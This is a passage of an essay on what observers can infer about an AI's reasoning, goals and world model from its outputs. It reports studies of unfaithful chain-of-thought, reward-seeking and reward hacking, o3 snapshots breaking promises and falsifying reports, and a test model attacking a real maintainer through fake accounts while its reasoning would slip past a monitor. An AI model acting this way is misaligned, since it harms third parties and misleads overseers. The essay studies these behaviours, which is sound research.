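An observer who only wants to know about interiors can skip step 5. If the team wrote down exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, she and the machine would give the same outputs for an hour, even though she would be thinking of answers while the machine searched a list.

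### What a limit on size rules out

Nobody could build Block's machine as he describes it. He starts from an old estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because the view he attacks is about what intelligence *is*, and a conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim whether or not anyone could build it.

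This is a good reply to a definition, but an observer studying a real actor can assume that the actor fits in the universe. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), shows how useful this assumption is. He imagines a room containing a book and a person who can't add. Somebody passes in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to use the book to find their sum and pass it out.

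Book A lists the answers. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on for twenty levels, and copies out the number printed there without doing any addition. Every level has 10¹⁰ branches, so Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Levesque puts the limit of what anyone could build at about 10²⁰ entries, but a book of that size would be no use, because the probability that it covers a randomly chosen list is 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

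Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that somebody who follows Book B really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition, because the same instructions work for longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change.

If a sealed box of ordinary size returns the right sum for a list that the observer has just chosen at random, the observer can conclude that the box worked it out. A box that size can't have stored the answer, and a guess would be right at best about once in 30 billion tries. Given the limit on size, a single input and output are enough to establish an interior detail. The box has to be sealed because a size limit doesn't stop it from getting answers from elsewhere. Jones needs almost no memory for his chess, and a small program can pass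 every question on to a larger one.

The size limit doesn't show which computation the box performs. Levesque's Book D has a 100 × 100 table and takes the digits two at a time. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That is 10²⁰ sums, which is just about possible. To add 36 and 59, a reader of Book B looks up 6 + 9, writes down 5, carries 1 and gets 9 in the next column. A reader of Book D looks up 36 and 59 together, finds 95, and has nothing to carry. Levesque counts all three methods as addition, in base 10 for Book B, base 100 for Book D and base 10¹⁰ for Book C. This answers his question of whether the person is adding, but an observer who wants to know how the person adds has only ruled out Book A.

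Levesque also infers that nobody could keep up an unrestricted conversation in Chinese without understanding Chinese. This seems less secure, because every compact way to get sums right is recognisably a way of adding, but a machine could combine several methods to hold a conversation. Block suggests one with a modest stock of prepared conversations and some tricks for changing the subject, which might do as well as a bored or distracted person. He also imagines a computer that works out what somebody would type by calculating the changes in all their neurons. It stores no conversations, so it doesn't need a bigger table for a longer test. Block thinks that it probably wouldn't be intelligent either. Whether or not he is right, we can't use a limit on the size of tables to distinguish it from the person it copies.

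### Written reasoning is another output

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a *chain of thought*. The model produces this text in the same way as the answer, one token at a time, so the text is one more output. It appears to supply the missing intermediate conclusions and the considerations that decided the answer, but whether it matches what happened inside the model has to be tested.

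*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. The model used something like Book D, a stored result for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, along with components that calculate. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, as in Book B.

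An observer with only black-box access to a model can still test, by changing the input, whether the model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The observer asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the observer can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

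Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the answer options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

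Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that, in the same study, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. It also notes that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

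Young's own experiment shows that these rates depend heavily on the set-up. He used the same six types of hint on twelve models with public weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge, Claude Sonnet 4, used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Changing the judge raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.9% with a method that searched for key phrases first. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of the models, but even the more lenient method found no acknowledgment in about 17% of all the cases.

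What an observer can learn also depends on which text it can read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the twelve models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a related analysis of 10,506 cases, in 11.8% of which neither text mentioned the hint.

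The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), tested eleven more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model had shown it could answer. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of data next to the question. The complex hint required the model to calculate that answer, for instance as (X + D) mod 4. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Counting A as 0, that points to option C.

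All eleven models followed the simple hint more often than they would have picked that option without it. The unacknowledged excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, this unacknowledged excess fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hint fairly often, but almost always showed the calculation.

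The likely explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to do the working in the text if following the hint takes more than that. Emmons and colleagues proposed this in 2025 after a similar experiment on Google's Gemini models. The argument is the same as Levesque's, with a limit on computation per token in place of a limit on memory. This limit rules out some hidden processes, so an observer can infer something about the interior from the outputs. But a model that ignores a complex hint may be unable to decode it or may just be less inclined to use it, and Dhoot and colleagues say they can't tell which from their experiment. They also found that models often wrote out the working for hints they could have decoded without it. An observer can't rely on that habit, because training that penalised such disclosures might remove it.

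In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A short text can't include everything that happened in a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe real steps. In their own tests on small models, at least 80% of the texts left out the hint. But when they replaced some of those texts with three dots, the answer often changed, so the model had been using what it wrote. They also drew many samples for each question. When the hint cited a Stanford professor, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 samples from Google's Gemma 3 mentioned the professor.

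They are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, but the sampling result is weaker than it looks. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it about 89% of the time, but someone who read only one sample would usually see no mention of it. With two other types of hint, more samples made little difference. Whether we call the text unfaithful or incomplete, an observer who relies on it doesn't learn what caused the answer.

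### Whether a hidden difference matters

A behaviourist would say that the observer has lost nothing important. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist John Watson proposed in 1913 that psychology should study behaviour instead of consciousness, and B. F. Skinner later excluded inner physiological processes too. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, made a similar point about language. If a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its mechanism. Block partly agrees, writing that if Martians talked and acted just as we do, it would be chauvinism to deny that they think merely because their brains work differently. The general principle is that if two actors would give the same outputs to every input, any remaining difference between them doesn't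 matter.

The principle applies to a complete table of behaviour, which no observer has. Actors that match on a finite record may still differ later, as the two-state and 51-state lamp boxes do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to study the internals of neural networks. Two models may get the same results even though one relies on features that hold up in new situations and the other relies on shortcuts that don't. This hidden difference affects behaviour, but in situations the observer hasn't seen yet.

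Actors with equivalent behaviour can start to behave differently when something changes them. Levesque's Books A, B and D give the same answers, but a single misprint in each would affect them differently. Suppose the entry for 6 + 9 in Book B reads 14. Adding twenty ten-digit numbers means looking up about 200 pairs of digits, leaving aside the carrying, and each look-up has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the bad entry. About 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of lists therefore come out wrong. Book D has 10,000 entries and needs only about 100 look-ups per list, so one misprint spoils about 1% of lists. In Book A, one misprint spoils one list in 10²⁰⁰.

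Deliberate changes also vary in how much behaviour they affect. Deleting one corridor from the delivery robot's floor plan changes every route that used it, but correcting one entry in a table of turns changes only that turn. The effect of changing a trained network is harder to predict. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps learning after its release, the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the model's measured performance stays the same.

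A behaviourist could count misprints and retraining as further inputs, since the observer decides what counts as an input. The three books would then never have been equivalent. This saves the principle, but the behaviourist must then concede that interior details matter to anyone who has seen only the undamaged actor and needs to know what it will do after an update. The only remaining differences would be those that no input, damage or retraining could reveal. They would not affect predictions, but they might still bear on Block's question of whether the actor thinks.

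### Interior details that outputs reveal

Outputs do sometimes reveal interior details. If an actor's sums go wrong only when a 6 and a 9 are in the same column, it is almost certainly working in base ten with a faulty table. Timing can also help. As Levesque notes, the multiplication method children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while a method from 1962 takes about n^1.58. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore multiplies the work by four with the school method and by three with the other. Both methods give the same products, but an observer who timed the actor could tell which one it was using, as long as it didn't pad its time.

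In 2024, researchers recovered the hidden width of production language models through their public interfaces. The hidden width is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token between layers, and developers often keep it secret. The outputs establish only a minimum, because a wider network could produce the same outputs without using the extra width. The researchers could treat the minimum as the true width because they knew what kind of network the models used, and such networks seldom have unused width.

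## When the actor's goals are known, and when they must be supplied or inferred

Besides inputs and outputs, an observer may have a stated goal, such as the one on the delivery robot's instruction sheet. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) relate an actor's goal to its policy and its *world model*, a set of predictions of what each action leads to in each situation. Given any two of the three, an observer can try to work out the third.

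Suppose the robot can reach room 12 by an east route or a west route. Someone who knows that it wants to arrive as early as possible, and that it expects the east route to be quicker, can predict that it will go east. This is planning. Someone who sees it go west, and knows that it expects the east route to be quicker, can infer that it wants something besides speed, such as to avoid the kitchen on the east side. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. And someone who sees it go west, and knows that it cares only about speed, can infer that it expects the west route to be quicker, perhaps because its map shows a locked door to the east. (Richens and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently capable actor, this last kind of inference can recover an accurate world model.)

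An observer who knows only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model. The robot's turn to the west is equally consistent with a dislike of the kitchen and a belief that a door is locked. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that more data won't fix this. Without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone.

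McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that a theorist who knows a system's complete policy can always describe the system as acting as if it believed it was in some environment and wanted some event to happen there. The description may be trivial. For example, if the event will happen whatever the system does, then anything it does is a perfect way to bring the event about. Usually, more than one informative description fits as well. McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength, because they regard talk of goals as a choice the theorist makes, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know which goal the robot will still be pursuing after the locks change.

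### Where a goal can come from

An actor often receives its goal as an instruction. An outsider knows this goal if they wrote the instruction or if the owner shows it to them, but companies that build products on language models often keep their standing instructions private. An agent that studies itself can read its instructions, since they are among its inputs, but it can't assume that they came from a person. According to Levine, hundreds of the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were pursuing a goal that another AI agent had supplied.

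Developers also state goals by publishing a specification of how a model should behave or by choosing the reward that trains it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called a *grader* scores the actor's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outsiders seldom see the details of the reward. Even when they do, it may not match what the developer wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an AI player in a boat-racing game that never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. The actor may also learn a goal that differs from the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI player that earned its reward by collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right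 instead.

An agent that studies itself has no advantage here. Training gave it dispositions by changing its weights, and it doesn't receive its weights as an input. It may have read its developer's specification, but so may anyone else, and the specification describes the dispositions the developer hoped to produce.

An observer who can talk to the actor can ask about its goals, and an agent can ask itself the same question. In both cases the answer is another output. The actor may be wrong about its goals, or it may have been trained to describe them in a particular way.

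That leaves behaviour, which an outsider can use whenever there is a record of it. To infer its own goals this way, an agent needs a record of its past actions, which a language model usually lacks at the start of a new conversation. Botelho and colleagues' observer found a goal by looking for what the final states of all successful runs had in common. Inverse reinforcement learning is more general because the observer doesn't need to know when a run has succeeded.

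### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning represents a goal as a *reward function*, R, which assigns a number to each step the actor might take. A rational actor chooses the steps with the highest total reward, usually after discounting later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a method for inferring the rewards from the actor's choices.

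Say the robot can go through the kitchen and reach the room on its second step, or go round by the corridors and reach it on its third. Arriving is worth 10, entering the kitchen costs 5, and γ is 0.9. The two routes are then worth

kitchen: −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4

corridors: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

so the robot takes the corridors. An observer who knows the building, but not the rewards, can reason in the other direction. If the kitchen had no cost, going through it would be worth 9, which is 0.9 more than the corridor route. The cost must therefore be at least 0.9, but it could be 1 or 1,000.

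To narrow this down, the observer can lengthen the corridors and see when the robot stops using them. If the robot would arrive on the ninth step, the corridor route is worth 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3, and the robot still chooses it. If it would arrive on the tenth, the route is worth about 3.9, and the robot goes through the kitchen instead. The kitchen route must therefore be worth between 3.9 and 4.3, so the penalty for entering the kitchen is between about 4.7 and 5.1. This is why, as Richens and colleagues point out, an observer needs to know the best policy in several environments to determine a reward fully.

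Some uncertainty about the rewards remains, however many buildings the observer tries. The calculation assumed that arriving was worth 10. If we double every reward, the two routes are worth 8 and 16.2, and the robot makes the same choice. If every reward is zero, both routes are worth nothing, so taking the corridors is as good as any other choice. A reward function of zeros fits every possible policy, so an observer has to exclude it by assumption.

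Another kind of change is harder to spot. Give each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the robot moves from s to s′, replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Entering the kitchen now earns −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, and going on to the room earns 10 − 10 = 0. The kitchen route is still worth 4 in total and the corridor route 8.1, so the robot's behaviour doesn't change. But anyone who read the new rewards one at a time would think that the robot liked the kitchen and, once inside, had no interest in delivering the parcel. The robot's behaviour also stays the same for any other Φ that is 0 at the destination, where the trip ends. The amount a place's potential adds when the robot arrives is cancelled when it leaves, so the values of all routes from the same starting place change by the same amount, which depends only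 on that place's potential.

These ambiguities matter little to an observer who wants to predict the robot's routes, because all the versions rank the routes in the same order (apart from the zeros, which don't rank them at all). Levine describes a similar result about choices between gambles, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an actor's preferences satisfy four consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function u, and the only other functions that fit are those of the form au + b, with a positive. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of a punctual delivery and a 30% chance of none. If a punctual delivery has a utility of 1 and no delivery has a utility of 0, a late one must have a utility of 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 100 it would be 70, but both scales describe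 the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

A much more serious problem is that the observer has assumed the robot knows the building. Levine imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who assumed the map was right would infer that the drone's goal was to deliver pizza to the highway. That goal would fit every recorded flight, but it would lead to a wrong prediction as soon as somebody corrected the map.

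### An actor that might be bad at getting what it wants

Even when the observer knows what the actor believes, inferring the actor's goals requires an assumption about how competently it pursues them. People regularly fail to get things they want and could have had, so failure doesn't always mean they wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an actor into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

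They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so no further observation could help. Even then, for any reward whatsoever, some planner makes it compatible with the policy. For example, these pairs all produce the robot's actual route:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10 for arriving, −5 for entering the kitchen | Chooses the highest total |
| −10 for arriving, 5 for entering the kitchen | Chooses the lowest total |
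| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list of moves, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move the robot in fact makes, 0 for any other | Chooses the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each move the robot in fact makes, 0 for any other | Chooses the lowest immediate reward |

The robot in the second row aims to avoid delivering parcels, but it always chooses the option that serves this goal worst. By that goal, the kitchen route scores −4 and the corridor route scores −8.1, so the robot takes the corridor route.

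Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the right pair by choosing the simplest one that fits the data, as scientists usually do with theories. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to any program that describes a compatible pair turns it into a description of the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Another short program can build any of the pairs in the last three rows from the policy, so those pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The pair in the second row differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

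When the actor is a person, the sensible pair is probably more complex than the pairs in the last three rows. A correct description of somebody's goals and biases has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes, so a description of somebody's biases contains judgments that aren't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also point out that a pair's complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but they would already need to know the pair to do so.

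An observer who only wants to predict the robot's route can use any row of the table, because they all predict the same one. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the actor or repair it. If an engineer gave the robot a flawless planner and left its reward unchanged, the robot in the first row would carry on as before, while the robot in the second row would go to the kitchen and stop delivering parcels. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want in order to act on it. They use an earlier theorem to show that if such a system can't rule out any reward, whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward will be at least half the worst possible.

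### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The usual remedy is to assume that the actor is roughly rational. Many methods assume that it chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the option's value, so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An observer can then use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how strong a preference is. If the corridors had a value of 8.1 and the kitchen a value of 4, the robot would take the corridors about 98% of the time. An observer who instead saw it go through the kitchen on one trip in ten could infer that the values differed by only ln 9, or about 2.2.

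This works well if the mistakes are random, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose an error in the robot's table of turns sends it down the same dead end every morning. An observer who assumes random mistakes will conclude that the robot likes the dead end. Researchers have built methods that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the preferences, but these methods can find only the biases their designers included.

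Levine gives a reason to expect actors to be roughly rational. An actor that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap as it trades in a circle, and competition tends to remove actors like that. This helps justify assuming that an actor is maximising something. It doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table, because competition acts on behaviour and the actors in all five rows behave alike.

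Watching the actor in more environments, which helped so much with the cost of the kitchen, doesn't help here either. A perverse planner with the opposite reward would make the same choices in every building as a sensible planner with the original reward. Knowing the actor's beliefs would prevent the mistake about the pizza drone, but it wouldn't rule out the perverse planner, because a robot with an accurate map could still be trying to fail at its goal.

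Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable mistake, as people already do when they judge what others want and where they have gone wrong. Our judgments often agree, so we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone. They hope that, given a few such assumptions, an observer could infer the rest from data. That seems plausible for humans, who have a lot in common. For a machine, the best evidence may be how somebody built it. If the delivery robot's programmers wrote a route planner that looks for the shortest path, nobody needs to worry about the perverse version. But this evidence comes from inside the robot, and it isn't available for a neural network, whose planner nobody wrote.

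### When an actor claims that its target isn't real

An observer can sometimes change one of a language model's beliefs, leave almost everything else alone and see whether the model acts differently, which is nearly impossible to do with a person. A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to try this with a model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project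 and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. An actor that believed they weren't real would behave as Mythos 5 did, but so would one that didn't care whether they were. The two call for different remedies, because better information would help only the mistaken actor.

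To separate these explanations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave Mythos 5 an edited summary of its work. A model continues from such a summary when it has done more work than it can keep in view. The researchers produced the summary for the moment just before the attack and made up to 16 edits, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

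It took an average of about four edits for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 edits it went on with the attack in every run. With an added section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A lack of information can't explain this, but the result doesn't establish plain indifference either, since a model may accept a fact when asked about it and then fail to use it, or explain it away, in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, which they call motivated reasoning. They found that Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project to mean that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such assistants would have the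 same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all pointing to a simulated maintainer, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

Sixteen edits about the facts in the summary had no measurable effect on the attacks, but the last change, an explicit prohibition, stopped 22 out of 25. Mythos 5 seems to have been much more sensitive to a direct order than to evidence that it would hurt someone. However, the replay really was a simulation. If Mythos 5 suspected this while it worked, some of its claims about simulated people were correct, though that would not explain why it gave a different answer when asked.

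Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. The replay makes a similar comparison for language models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran it on seven models, and six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between what the models said and did remained in only three. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it realised more often that someone might be testing its alignment. They excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

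In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 did worst in both investigations, but how often other models attack evidently depends on the set-up.

An observer could not have found the gap by reading the models' reasoning. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11–57% of the time, depending on the model. When it did, the model often added that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that such claims would probably have got past Anthropic's program for monitoring transcripts, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

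### Two goals that lead to the same good behaviour

An actor that behaves well raises the same problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models follow the goals intended for them. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused. We would expect this result from models that share their developers' goals, but also from models that aim for a high score and expect honest work to earn it. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind *reward-seekers*. A record of behaviour can distinguish the two kinds only if the actor believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer intended.

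Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models that belief. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in an invented world where a grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority wanted, and didn't show any AI model acting on those preferences, which the copies could have imitated.

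Most of the preferences were trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model believes that the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes, and the other copy believes the reverse. Let r₁ be how often the first copy uses single quotes, and r₂ how often the second does. The model tends to follow the grader's preference if r₁ − r₂ is positive, and users' preference if it is negative.

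An earlier version of the experiment described only one authority at a time, and it failed. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law preferred a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the size of the change didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. Describing two authorities with conflicting preferences removes most of this problem, because a model can't please both.

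To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the grader-pleasing version, r₁ − r₂ was 81 percentage points on one style preference when users were the other authority. On the three other sets of tasks, the method was right about two of the versions, but the user-pleasing one slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which had moved it towards users from an original model that already favoured the grader. They may be right, but their explanation implies that the method is better at showing how a model's allegiance has changed than at showing which authority it favours.

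The main experiment makes such a comparison across four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever authority opposed it. The snapshots differed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. It is therefore unlikely that later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pairing.

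Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
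|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An observer who saw only those runs would have thought it more trustworthy than the early one. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar pattern. The snapshots had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show that good behaviour can depend almost entirely on what a model believes about its grader.

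The method measures how much the actor's behaviour depends on those beliefs in the kind of task tested, but not why. It would give the same result for a model that values high scores for their own sake and for one that wants to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other goal later. The models' written reasoning is an incomplete guide here too. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

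An observer with only black-box access can't repeat this experiment, since it involves training the actor. The observer could instead state the grader's preference in the prompt, as AISI's researchers did with facts about the maintainer. Højmark and colleagues avoided this partly because a capable model may see through it. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. A model that cares about users would have given the same answer, so an observer couldn't detect the reward-seeking from the answer alone.

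## Recovering an actor's world model when its goals are known

An observer who can set an actor's goals can use the actor's choices to find out what it knows about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues prove that this works for any actor that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Their procedure needs only black-box access.

### What the actor has to be able to do

The actor in the theorem is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes a goal as an input and acts on it. For example, a delivery robot might receive new instructions every morning. The actor's environment has a finite number of states, and the actor can always see which one it is in. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. The full list of these probabilities is the world model that the observer wants. Richens and colleagues also assume that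 the actor can get from any state to any other, even after a mistake.

The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, such as collecting a parcel, then taking it to room 12, then returning to the dock. A chain's *depth*, n, is its number of sub-goals, which is 3 here. Several chains joined by "or" form one goal, whose depth is that of the longest chain.

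The actor can be imperfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible actor. If the best possible actor achieves a goal 80% of the time, an actor with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The actor must meet this standard on every goal up to depth n, but the theorem assumes nothing about how the actor works or was trained.

### A choice between two bets

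Suppose that the post room has a sticky door, which opens on 30% of the robot's pushes and swings shut again afterwards. The observer doesn't know the 30% and wants to learn it from the robot. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- flash the green light, then push the door five times and have it open at most k times; or
- flash the red light, then push the door five times and have it open more than k times.

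The two alternatives are incompatible, and the robot's first action commits it to one of them. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more likely result. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% | red |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | green |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | green |
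| 3 | 97% | 3% | green |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 1, so the observer divides 1 by the number of pushes, 5, and gets an estimate of 0.2. A robot with a δ of 0.1 must switch at the same point, but by a narrow margin. At k = 1, red would give it a 47.2% chance of success, and it needs at least 47.5%, which is nine-tenths of green's 52.8%.

With 50 pushes, the estimate is much better. The robot switches at k = 15, so the observer's estimate is exactly 0.3. Even a robot that did only half as well as possible would have to switch between 14 and 16, which gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

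The observer needs only the colour of the first light, and doesn't have to watch the robot push anything. The observer can find the switching point for 50 pushes in about six questions by starting in the middle of the range and halving it each time. To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

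### How large the error can be

Let N be the number of pushes and k* the switching point. At the switch the two bets are nearly even. The chance of k* or more openings and the chance of k* or fewer are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 47% for a δ of 0.1. A number with that much probability on both sides can't be far from the average number of openings, NP. Chebyshev's inequality, in its one-sided form, makes this precise. The chance that a quantity is t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), so t² can be at most 1/(1 − δ), and the same holds below the average. The standard deviation here is √(NP(1 − P)), so

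|k* − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ))

Each push adds two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result, and the light adds one more. The depth n is therefore 2N + 1. Dividing both sides by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

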